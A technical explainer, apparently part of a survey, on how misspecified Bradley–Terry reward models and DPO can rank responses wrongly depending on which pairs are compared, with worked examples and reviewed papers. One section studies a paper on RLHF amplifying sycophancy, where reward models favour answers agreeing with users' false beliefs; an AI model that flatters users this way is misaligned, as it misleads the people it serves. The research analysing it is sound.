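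Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the true reward identifies the same best response. They call this property order consistency and propose training ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative to Bradley–Terry. Their argument holds when picking the best of several responses to one prompt. But a developer who weighs reward against a penalty for changing the model, or averages it over prompts, also needs the differences between rewards to be right.

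The proof still works without uniform comparisons as long as all responses face the same mix of opponents, because $G$ is then the same function for all of them. Responses face the same mix if both responses in each pair are independent draws from one fixed policy, or if every response is compared with the same reference answer. A dataset collected from a single language model can therefore have very uneven pair frequencies and still give the correct order.

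### A reversal with four responses

The fitted order can be wrong when responses are compared with different alternatives. Suppose four responses have true rewards $a = 1$, $b = 0.9$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0$, and the true link is linear. The dataset contains only the pairs $a$–$c$, $c$–$d$ and $b$–$d$, each equally often.

These comparisons form a chain, so the logistic fit can reproduce all three probabilities exactly. It puts $a$ above $c$ by $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, $c$ above $d$ by the same amount, and $b$ above $d$ by $\log 19 \approx 2.94$. It therefore puts $b$ above $a$ by about 0.75, although $a$ would beat $b$ 55% of the time.

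| Pair | In the data? | True win probability of the first | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$–$c$ | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $c$–$d$ | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $b$–$d$ | yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| $a$–$b$ | no | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| $b$–$c$ | no | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| $a$–$d$ | no | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The misspecification level under the data distribution is zero, so held-out comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Comparing $a$'s 75% win rate against $c$ with $b$'s 95% win rate against $d$ requires a link. Under the logistic link, a response that wins 95% of the time is much further ahead of its opponent than under the linear link.

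Learning the link from these data would not help. Any increasing link implies that $a$ leads $c$ and $c$ leads $d$ by the same amount $s$, and that $b$ leads $d$ by some larger amount $u$. Then $a$ is better than $b$ exactly when $2s$ exceeds $u$, which is true for some increasing links but not others.

Raw win rates would not help either, since $b$ wins 95% of its comparisons and $a$ only 75%. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that when some pairs are missing, Borda rankings can be wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model is true. It also constructs complete preference matrices, close to the Bradley–Terry class, for which a Bradley–Terry ranking and the Borda ranking disagree. A maximum-likelihood fit to uniform comparisons always agrees with the Borda ranking, so the agreement comes from this way of fitting the model, not from the model itself.

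Direct comparisons of $a$ with $b$ correct the order once there are enough of them. Let them be $w$ times as frequent as each of the other pairs. At the point where the fitted rewards of $a$ and $b$ are equal, the win-rate conditions reduce to

$$\Lambda^{-1}(0.95 - 0.05w) = 2\,\Lambda^{-1}(0.75 + 0.05w),$$

which gives $w \approx 0.53$. With fewer direct comparisons than this, the fit still ranks $b$ first, even though every direct comparison in the unlimited dataset comes from a pair that $a$ wins 55% of the time. At $w = 1$, it puts $a$ ahead by only 0.08.

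If the logistic link is correct, the choice of pairs affects how precise the estimates are, but not what they converge to. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) describes results showing that all $n$ rewards can be estimated accurately from randomly chosen pairs when each item is compared with only on the order of $\log n$ others.

### Learners that choose their own comparisons

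An adaptive learner changes $q$ over time, so under a wrong link it also changes the model that its fit converges to. MinMaxDB draws both responses independently from one distribution, which is safe within a single round. But that distribution changes between rounds, so the pooled pairs need not be distributed like independent draws from a single distribution. For example, a learner that spends a third of its rounds drawing from $a$ and $c$, a third from $c$ and $d$, and a third from $b$ and $d$ collects the same comparisons as in the four-response example, plus duels of a response with itself.

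Whether such a learner recovers depends on which pairs it compares next. After 1,000 comparisons of each of the three pairs, a learner that compares its two top-ranked responses, $a$ and $b$, needs about 530 more comparisons, on average, to correct their order. A learner that keeps comparing its top-ranked response, $b$, with the reference answer $d$ never corrects the order, because further wins at the expected 95% rate leave the fit unchanged.

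According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), estimates may be unstable if the network of comparisons is sparse or poorly connected. More data on the same pairs reduces that instability, but if the link is wrong, it only makes the learner more certain of the wrong order.

One remedy is to reweight the likelihood. The win-rate condition involves only the weights in the objective, so a learner that knows how often it draws each pair can weight comparisons by the inverse of that frequency and recover the Borda order. Every pair must have some chance of appearing, and rare pairs make the estimate noisy. If a learner draws each of two responses 1% of the time, it compares them in one round in 5,000, and each such comparison must count as much as thousands of comparisons between common responses.

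### Cycles

If preferences contain a cycle, no order agrees with all of them, and the fitted order can depend entirely on $q$. In the earlier cycle, $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each two thirds of the time. If $q$ is uniform, each response wins half its comparisons, so the fit assigns equal rewards and predicts even odds for every pair.

Now suppose $a$ and $c$ are compared half as often as each of the other pairs. Solving the win-rate conditions gives $a$ the highest reward and $c$ the lowest, and the fitted model predicts that $a$ beats $c$ 58% of the time, when the true rate is 33%. If $a$ and $c$ are never compared, the prediction rises to 80%. A developer could make any of the three responses rank first by choosing which pair to under-sample.

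When the cycle is lopsided, the arbitrariness remains even under uniform sampling. The fit ranks the Borda winner first, and adding copies of $c$ to the list changed that winner in the earlier lopsided cycle. If there were a true reward and an increasing link, duplicates could not change the winner.

### Two groups of annotators

Preferences may have no reward function even when they contain no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to one group and 40% to another, and each group follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. The numbers in the table are invented.

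| Response | Reward, 60% group | Reward, 40% group | Average reward | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 48.8% |
| $b$ | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 46.1% |
| $c$ | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 55.0% |

In the pooled data, $c$ beats $a$ 55.4% of the time, $a$ beats $b$ 53.1%, and $c$ beats $b$ 54.6%. To fit these rates, a reward function would have to rank $c$ first and $b$ last. The reward gap between $c$ and $b$ would then be larger than the gap between $c$ and $a$, so $c$ would have to beat $b$ more often than it beats $a$. It beats $b$ less often, so no reward function fits the data under any increasing link.

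With uniform comparisons, the fit follows the win rates and puts $a$ above $b$ by about 0.07, although $b$'s average reward is 0.8 higher. The strength of the smaller group's preference for $b$ has little effect because the logistic curve is nearly flat at a reward difference of 5. Even a difference of 50 would add less than a percentage point to the win probability. The ranking also depends on whom the developer recruits, since $b$ would beat $a$ 56% of the time if the two groups were equally large.

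Average reward is a meaningful standard only if the two groups' rewards are comparable. A Bradley–Terry reward measures how consistently people choose, and someone may consistently choose an answer they only slightly prefer. The fit counts wins and has no principled way of weighing one group's interests against the other's.

### The sycophancy counterexample

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an example in which misspecification reverses a conclusion about bias. The paper studies prompts in which a user states a false belief, and defines the reward gap as the average fitted reward of answers that agree with the belief minus that of answers that correct it. If training optimises the reward only weakly, agreement becomes more common when the gap is positive and less common when it is negative.

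The paper defines the tilt of a set of preferences as the average log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, and proves that the tilt equals the gap when the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model. In the counterexample, answers $a$ and $b$ agree with the user, while $c$ and $d$ correct the user's error. A base policy produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and each comparison is between two independent draws from this policy.

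| Agreeing vs correcting | Share of such comparisons | Agreeing answer wins | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ vs $c$ | 12.5% | 41.4% | $-0.35$ |
| $a$ vs $d$ | 4.2% | 12.6% | $-1.94$ |
| $b$ vs $c$ | 62.5% | 35.6% | $-0.59$ |
| $b$ vs $d$ | 20.8% | 98.0% | $3.89$ |

The tilt is $+0.316$, which suggests that the reward will favour agreement. But the fit gives $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ rewards of about $-0.27$, $0.02$, $0.15$ and $-0.28$, and the gap is $-0.066$. Recomputing the tilt and the gap from the win probabilities confirms both values.

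The win-rate condition explains the reversal. Adding the conditions for $a$ and $b$ cancels the comparisons between them, so the fitted model must match the overall rate at which agreeing answers beat correcting ones, which is only 48.4%. The lopsided pair $b$–$d$ dominates an average of log odds but has little more than a proportional effect on an average of win rates.

Misspecification happens to make the reward less sycophantic here than the tilt suggests. If we swap the labels so that $c$ and $d$ are the agreeing answers, both signs reverse, and the fitted reward favours agreement even though the tilt suggests a reward that favours correction.

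The paper also proves a limit on how far the two can diverge. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the fitted model's average error in win probability on comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers, and suppose all the true and fitted probabilities for them lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \text{tilt} - \frac{\bar\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

In the counterexample, $\bar\varepsilon$ is about 0.17 and $\delta$ is 0.02, so the last term is nearly 9 and the bound is uninformative. If all the probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, a tilt of 0.316 would guarantee a positive gap only when the average error was below 2.8 percentage points.

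The paper also reports scoring agreeing and correcting answers with three public reward models, which gave a positive gap on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This doesn't show how much of the gap comes from misspecification. Annotators may simply prefer agreement, and the paper notes that the two sets of answers, generated under different instructions, may also differ in style.

### Methods that do not assume a link

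If a reward function exists and only the link is unknown, a learner can try to avoid assuming the link's exact shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* fits a link that never decreases but may be flat in places. Two responses with different fitted rewards can then have a predicted win probability of exactly one half, which the paper considers appropriate when the data cannot separate them. It recommends ranking responses by average predicted win probability instead of fitted reward.

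Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use only the direction of each preference. Their method trains a policy for a sequential task, such as controlling a robot. In each iteration, it

1. adds a small random vector to the policy's parameters,
2. runs the original and the altered policy,
3. asks $N$ times which of two batches of $D$ runs is better, and
4. moves the parameters along the random vector if the altered policy wins the majority vote, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

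Under any increasing link that gives even odds for equal rewards, the option with the higher reward is preferred with probability above one half, so the update does not depend on which such link is correct.

The method still needs several assumptions. The link must be smooth, increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. The preference between two batches may depend only on the difference between their average returns, where a run's return is its total reward. Expected return must also vary smoothly with the policy's $d$ parameters. After $T$ iterations with runs of length $H$, the expected size of the gradient is then at most of order

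$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Phi'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\nu_D}\right),$$

up to logarithmic factors. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy would hardly improve it, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

More iterations and votes do not remove the last term. In it, $\nu_D$ is the difference in expected return below which the comparisons may fail to identify the better policy, and it is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$. The difficulty resembles the one with two annotator groups. Suppose one policy always returns 1, while another returns 15 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher mean, 1.5, but under a logistic link it wins only 34% of comparisons between single runs. Larger batches help because they bring each batch's average return closer to the policy's mean, though people may find it hard to judge a large batch as a whole.

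Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with computer-generated comparisons. They compared it with ZPG, a similar method that inverts a logistic link to estimate the size of the difference, and with an evolution strategy that keeps whichever policy wins. The other two baselines were an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on a standard reward model. The table gives average final returns over 50 random seeds.

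| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the true link changed from logistic to linear, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points in each task, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. Under the linear link, the two methods' confidence intervals do not overlap on HalfCheetah but overlap slightly on Hopper.

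Some of these changes have causes other than a wrong link. The evolution strategy does not assume a link, yet its return fell by more than 400 on Hopper and rose on HalfCheetah. Changing the link also changes how noisy the comparisons are, so the experiment mixes two effects. Each update also used a single pair of runs, whereas the theory relies on large batches and many votes. Zhang and Ying attribute the good results to tasks that are nearly deterministic.

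### Learning the link and the policy together

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, estimates the link and the policy from the same comparisons. The aim is the policy with the highest reward among those within a fixed divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, this policy has the form $\pi^*(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{r^*(x,a)/\beta}$ for some $\beta > 0$. Solving for the reward gives

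$$r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,b) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right].$$

The win probability is therefore an unknown increasing function of the difference in brackets, which econometricians call an index. For any candidate policy, the learner can compute each comparison's index and check how well some increasing function of it fits the outcomes.

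Kallus develops three learners from this idea. PSPO finds the best-fitting increasing link for each candidate policy. OSPO estimates the link by a smooth regression of outcomes on the index, in a way that gives small errors in the link only a second-order effect on the policy. RSPO searches for a policy whose index tends to be higher in comparisons the first response won than in those it lost, which requires no link estimate.

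These learners allow any increasing link, but they need a different realizability assumption, that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ belongs to the class they search. The data must also cover the responses that $\pi_0$ can produce and be rich enough to determine the link's shape. Kallus shows that the data can determine this shape when they include sufficiently varied triples of responses, with all three pairs in each triple compared. For a triple $a$, $b$, $c$, the index from $a$ to $c$ must equal the index from $a$ to $b$ plus that from $b$ to $c$, and only a linear change of scale preserves such sums. The four-response chain contains no such triple, so its data could not determine the order of $a$ and $b$.

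The link must also be the same for all prompts. This assumption fails if annotators answer easy questions decisively and hard ones almost at random. Kallus considers a weaker assumption, under which the noise may vary with the prompt and the responses as long as the better response still wins more than half the time. Comparisons then show only which response has the higher reward. In a flexible class, many rewards rank the responses to every prompt the same way but lead to different policies, so the learner generally cannot identify the right one.

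The convergence guarantees also differ. Kallus proves that PSPO approaches the optimal policy but gives no rate. For one fairly rich class of policies, the error bound after $n$ comparisons shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for RSPO. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million comparisons reduce the OSPO bound to about 0.03 and the RSPO bound only to about 0.32.

In a synthetic experiment with ten responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons, Kallus used the link

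$$\Phi(u) = \tfrac12\Lambda\big(4(u-s)\big) + \tfrac12\Lambda\big(4(u+s)\big)$$

and varied $s$ from 0 to 1.5. At $s = 0$ the link is logistic. At $s = 1.5$ it is almost flat near zero, so a reward difference of 1 gives a win probability of only 56%, while a difference of 2 gives 94%. All the methods did well at $s = 0$. DPO got worse as $s$ grew, and so did RSPO, whose practical version uses a logistic loss. PSPO did less well overall but was hardly affected by the link, and OSPO did best at every value of $s$. The rewards in this experiment came from a policy in the learners' own class, so it does not test what happens when the optimal policy lies outside it.

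The second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on one comparison for each of 5,000 prompts. A separate reward model supplied the true rewards, and the same family of links generated the comparisons. DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic form, and the new methods were more robust. This time RSPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy. Kallus ran only four replications and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because the comparisons were simulated, the results don't test whether people's preferences share a single link.

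Both approaches still assume that a reward function exists. The pooled preferences of the two annotator groups above would violate that assumption, even though they contain no cycle. Zhang and Ying's proof measures progress by the policy's expected return, which is undefined when preferences contain a cycle. Each update could then move towards a policy that beats the current one, yet after enough updates the learner could be back where it started.

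## Fitting a reward class that is too small

A fitted reward can be wrong even if annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, because no function in the reward class may equal the true reward. Developers risk this whenever they train only the last layers of a network, or use a reward model much smaller than the language model it scores. With unlimited comparisons, maximum likelihood then converges to a pseudo-true reward, the function $r$ in the class $\mathcal R$ that minimises

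$$\sum_{a<b} q(a,b)\; D\Big(p^*(a,b)\,\Big\|\,\Lambda\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big).$$

As before, $q(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons that are between $a$ and $b$, and $\Lambda$ is the logistic function. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with the given probabilities. The pseudo-true reward is a projection of the true reward onto the class, and the most frequently compared pairs get the most weight in this projection. The pseudo-true reward therefore depends on $q$, as it does when the link is wrong.

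Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(a) = \theta^\top\phi(a)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{a<b} q(a,b)\,\big[\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big]\Big[\Lambda\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) - p^*(a,b)\Big] = 0.$$

With unrestricted rewards, the fitted model matched the win rate of every response. Here it is guaranteed to match only one number per feature, the average amount by which the winner's feature exceeds the loser's. If length is the only feature, the model reproduces how much longer winning responses are than losing ones on average.

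### Three responses and one feature

In an invented example, responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have feature values 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1 and 0.8. The reward class contains only multiples of the feature, $\theta \times \phi$, and the developer deploys the response with the highest fitted reward. This is $c$ if $\theta$ is positive and $a$ if it is negative. Since no value of $\theta$ leads the developer to deploy $b$, the best available response is $c$, whose true reward is 0.2 lower than that of $b$.

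If annotators compare only $a$ with $c$, then $\theta = 0.4$ fits perfectly and the developer deploys $c$. If they compare only $b$ with $c$, then $\theta = -0.2$ fits perfectly and the developer deploys $a$, at a loss of 1.

When the data contain both pairs, the matching condition determines the sign of $\theta$. Response $c$ beats $a$ 69% of the time and their features differ by 2, so the winner's feature is higher than the loser's by 0.76 on average. Response $b$ beats $c$ 55% of the time and their features differ by 1, so the winner's feature is lower by 0.10 on average. One comparison of $a$ with $c$ therefore balances about 7.6 comparisons of $b$ with $c$, and $\theta$ turns negative when comparisons of $b$ with $c$ exceed about 88% of the data.

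At 95%, the fit is $\theta \approx -0.10$. It predicts 53.8% of held-out comparisons correctly, while every positive $\theta$ predicts only 46.2% correctly. But any positive $\theta$ would lead to a loss of 0.2, compared with 1 for the fitted $\theta$. So the best-fitting reward does not always give the best policy the class allows, and choosing between reward models by held-out accuracy can make the policy worse.

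Some guarantee does survive. Suppose the developer deploys $\hat a$ when $a^*$ is truly best, so the fitted reward $\hat r$ puts $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^*$. Then

$$r^*(a^*) - r^*(\hat a) \;\le\; \big[r^*(a^*)-r^*(\hat a)\big] - \big[\hat r(a^*)-\hat r(\hat a)\big],$$

so the loss is at most the largest error in any reward difference. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derive a bound of this kind for policies trained with a Kullback–Leibler penalty. In the example, the largest error is 0.6 when annotators compare only $a$ with $c$, and 1.2 when they compare only $b$ with $c$. The bound is correct in both cases, but it depends on errors for pairs that nobody compared.

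### How a policy class fixes a reward class

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still has a reward class. It takes the relation between rewards and optimal policies given earlier, puts the policy it is training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and treats

$$\hat r_\theta(x,a) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}$$

as the reward in a Bradley–Terry likelihood. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_0$.

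If the network could represent every policy, these implicit rewards would include the true one, up to a shift for each prompt. But a network with $d$ parameters can produce only a $d$-dimensional surface of implicit rewards, while the full space of rewards has one dimension for every prompt-response pair. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that with unlimited data, DPO finds exactly the projection above, with this surface as the reward class.

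The example has three responses, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform ($\theta = 0$), so the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a common shift. If comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ dominate the data, DPO sets $\beta\theta$ close to 1 to match the true reward gap between them. This raises the probability of $a_1$ and lowers that of $a_2$, the best response. The trained policy is therefore more likely to produce $a_1$ than $a_2$, although annotators prefer $a_2$ to $a_1$ 73% of the time.

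The table shows the example's values for $\beta = 10$. The last column is the average reward minus the divergence penalty, and the reference policy scores 2 in both columns.

| Method and comparisons | $\beta\theta$ | Average true reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, only $a_1$–$a_3$ | 1.00 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, only $a_2$–$a_3$ | −2.00 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| DPO, only $a_1$–$a_2$ | −0.50 | 2.017 | 2.009 |
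| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.43 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| Maximising the true reward with penalty | −0.53 | 2.018 | 2.009 |

With only $a_1$–$a_3$ comparisons, training produces a worse policy than no training. With only $a_2$–$a_3$ comparisons, the policy moves in the right direction but so far that the penalty outweighs the gain. The example assumes unlimited data and an exact minimum, so neither noise nor poor optimisation causes the failure. The failure also occurs despite good coverage, since the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

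Moderate imbalance in the data can cause the reversal, which Gopalan and colleagues describe for highly imbalanced data. If the other two pairs are equally common, the matching condition implies that the reversal occurs once $a_1$–$a_3$ comparisons exceed about 65% of the total.

### A projection with different weights

Two-stage learning first fits a separate reward model, then trains the policy to maximise the fitted reward minus the penalty. Gopalan and colleagues analyse the second stage on the assumption that the first has found the true reward. For large $\beta$, the policy stays close to the reference policy, whose parameters are $\theta_0$, and the optimum is approximately

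$$\theta^* \approx \theta_0 + \frac1\beta F^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid x)\big].$$

The average is over prompts and the reference policy's responses, and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of $\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}^\top$.

This formula also gives the least-squares fit of the implicit reward to the true reward, with each response weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Two-stage learning therefore projects the true reward onto the same surface as DPO, but its weights don't depend on which pairs annotators compared. In the example, least squares gives $\beta\theta = (2-3)/2 = -0.5$. DPO gives a similar value, $-0.43$, when all pairs are equally common, because those pairs also give every response the same weight. The remaining difference comes from the curvature of the logistic function.

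Gopalan and colleagues use this geometry to correct DPO. Two rewards lead to the same policy in the second stage if their difference $\delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

Such a $\delta$ is a part of the reward that small changes to the policy cannot exploit. Their method, AuxDPO, adds $\delta$ to the implicit reward and fits $\theta$ and $\delta$ together, subject to this condition. In the example, the condition requires $\delta$ to be the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The true rewards then split in only one way:

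$$(2,3,1) = -0.5\,(1,-1,0) + (2.5,\,2.5,\,1).$$

AuxDPO therefore finds $\beta\theta = -0.5$ regardless of which pairs are compared most often, provided the comparisons connect all three responses. The general theorem guarantees that AuxDPO reaches the two-stage optimum, up to a small error, when $\beta$ is large enough.

The theorem has one auxiliary variable for every possible prompt and response, far more than the network has parameters, so many choices of $\delta$ meet the condition. The implementation has only two variables per training comparison, and Gopalan and colleagues expect there to be far fewer comparisons than parameters. The condition then has more equations than unknowns. If the gradients are linearly independent, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies it, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each batch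 and keep $\delta$ away from zero. The theorem does not cover this procedure, so the case for it is mostly empirical.

### Experiments with the correction

Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models and tested whether each gave the correct or preferred answer a higher score than the alternative. They used RewardBench V2, a set of preference comparisons, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When they trained on one part of a benchmark and tested on the rest, AuxDPO's gain over the untrained model was 6 to 11 points larger than DPO's. The table shows the harder case, in which they trained on a separate dataset, UltraFeedback. Entries are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the untrained model.

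| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench V2, DPO | RewardBench V2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 8.16 | 14.28 | 14.31 | 32.44 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 6.25 | 12.52 | 14.11 | 43.27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.34 | 22.22 | −8.16 | 18.36 |

IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, outperformed AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro with Llama3.2-1B, gaining 14.58%. In a further test, Llama3.1-8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

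These gains are large, but nobody knows the true reward behind the benchmarks, so the results cannot show how much of DPO's shortfall comes from misspecification. The auxiliary variables might also help by absorbing noisy labels. Gopalan and colleagues provide better evidence for the proposed mechanism by training only part of each network. They report a significant advantage for AuxDPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable, where the policy class is smallest.

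### Two-stage learning against DPO

The advantage of two-stage learning in this analysis depends on the assumption that the reward model is correct. Shi and colleagues drop that assumption and compare the two methods when the reward class, the policy class or both are too small. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score each policy by its true reward minus the penalty. The optimal policy in the table has the highest score among all policies.

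| True reward in the reward class | Optimal policy in the policy class | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both optimal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No, with matching classes | Equal |
| No | No, with one class larger | Either |

A reward class matches a policy class if it contains exactly the policy class's implicit rewards, up to shifts. Fitting a separate reward model then solves the same projection problem as DPO, so it brings no benefit. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a reward model limited to multiples of $(1,-1,0)$ would make the same mistakes as DPO.

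Shi and colleagues give an example in which two-stage learning is strictly better than DPO. It is equivalent to using the same one-parameter policies with true rewards of 12, 12 and 0, $\beta = 1$ and $\theta$ between $-2$ and 2. By symmetry, DPO stays at the uniform policy, which produces the zero-reward response a third of the time and scores 8. At either limit of $\theta$, the policy concentrates on one of the good responses and scores about 9.9, and two-stage learning with the true reward finds such a policy.

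AuxDPO would not help here. The true reward is the same for the first two responses, so $\delta$ can absorb all of it and leave $\theta$ at zero. The correction relies on a local approximation, but the better policies are far from the reference policy.

The result reverses when the policy is unrestricted but the reward model is restricted to multiples of $(1,-1,0)$. Two-stage learning then fits a constant reward and leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the optimal policy.

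The larger of two classes does not always perform better when neither contains the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a richer reward class makes two-stage learning worse than DPO. By direct calculation, the difference in score is only about 0.000005, so the case shows little more than that this can happen.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Online DPO collects new comparisons between responses from the policy it is training. This can help because, as Shi and colleagues show, improving the penalised reward is equivalent to reducing the squared error in reward differences, averaged over pairs drawn from the current policy. Ordinary DPO averages over the pairs in its dataset.

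They give an example with true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same policies as before. When all pairs are equally common, DPO settles at $\theta \approx 0.75$ and scores about 15.6. Comparisons of $a_2$ with $a_3$ keep $\theta$ low, because a positive $\theta$ ranks $a_3$ above $a_2$. Online DPO produces $a_2$ less often as $\theta$ rises, so those comparisons become rare. As a result, $\theta$ reaches its limit of 2, and online DPO scores about 20.3. Two-stage learning with a matching reward class and the original data would score only 15.6.

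Fresh data do not always help. In Shi and colleagues' numerical check with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, online DPO still converges to the uniform policy, even with PILAF, a sampling scheme that chooses pairs to cancel the varying slope of the logistic function. Their theorem for PILAF has an error term that grows with the size of the rewards and of the misfit, so its guarantee is weak when the class is far from the truth.

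### Which class is more likely to be too small

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is harder to represent than a reward. A reward model only has to score complete answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. The optimal policy's choice of each token must depend on how well the reference policy would be likely to continue from there, so the policy can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

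The same complexity can make DPO need more data even when both classes contain the truth. In one construction, only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. After $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. These bounds show an advantage for the reward model only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, that is roughly 14,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

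Shi and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They compared two-stage learning with online DPO and repeated each run three times. Freezing half of the policy's layers favoured two-stage learning, but in this test two-stage learning had the advantage of being given the true reward model instead of having to learn one. Freezing most of the reward model favoured DPO. With both restrictions, two-stage learning did worse.

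### Earlier bounds with a mismatch term

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the two methods for rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. They score policies by true reward alone, without subtracting the penalty. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, their bounds on the loss relative to the policy $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ with the highest true reward are

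$$\text{two-stage:}\quad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\|\pi_0) + \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}},$$

$$\text{DPO:}\quad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}\|\pi_0) + \frac{d_P}{\beta n} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*).$$

The first term is the loss in score from training with a penalty that the score does not include, and the second is statistical error. The last term is the mismatch. For two-stage learning, it is the distance $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{app}}$ from the true reward to its best linear fit, which more data does not reduce. For DPO, it is $\beta$ times the divergence between the best log-linear policy $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and the optimal penalised policy $\pi^*$. Nika and colleagues conclude that lowering $\beta$ as data accumulate can make DPO's mismatch vanish.

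That requires the divergence to grow more slowly than $1/\beta$, which it may not do. For any policy $\pi$, the quantity $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$ equals the penalised reward of $\pi^*$ minus that of $\pi$. As $\beta$ falls, the mismatch term therefore tends to the true reward of $\pi^{\mathrm{opt}}$ minus that of the best log-linear policy. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the best log-linear policy based on the single feature and a uniform reference policy chooses $c$ most of the time and $b$ about one time in ten, so the term tends to 0.19, not zero.

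Neither mismatch term depends on which pairs annotators compared, but in the same example, the choice of pairs determined whether the loss was 0.2 or 1.

### A weaker benchmark

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, change the benchmark instead. They analyse DPO, IPO and related methods together, as ways of minimising a loss on a fixed set of comparisons. Such methods cannot in general reach the equilibrium policy that serves as the target when preferences are arbitrary, so they compare the learner with a policy in its own class that minimises the expected loss separately for every prompt and pair of responses. This benchmark does not depend on which pairs the dataset contains. With DPO's loss and Bradley–Terry preferences, it is the optimal penalised policy.

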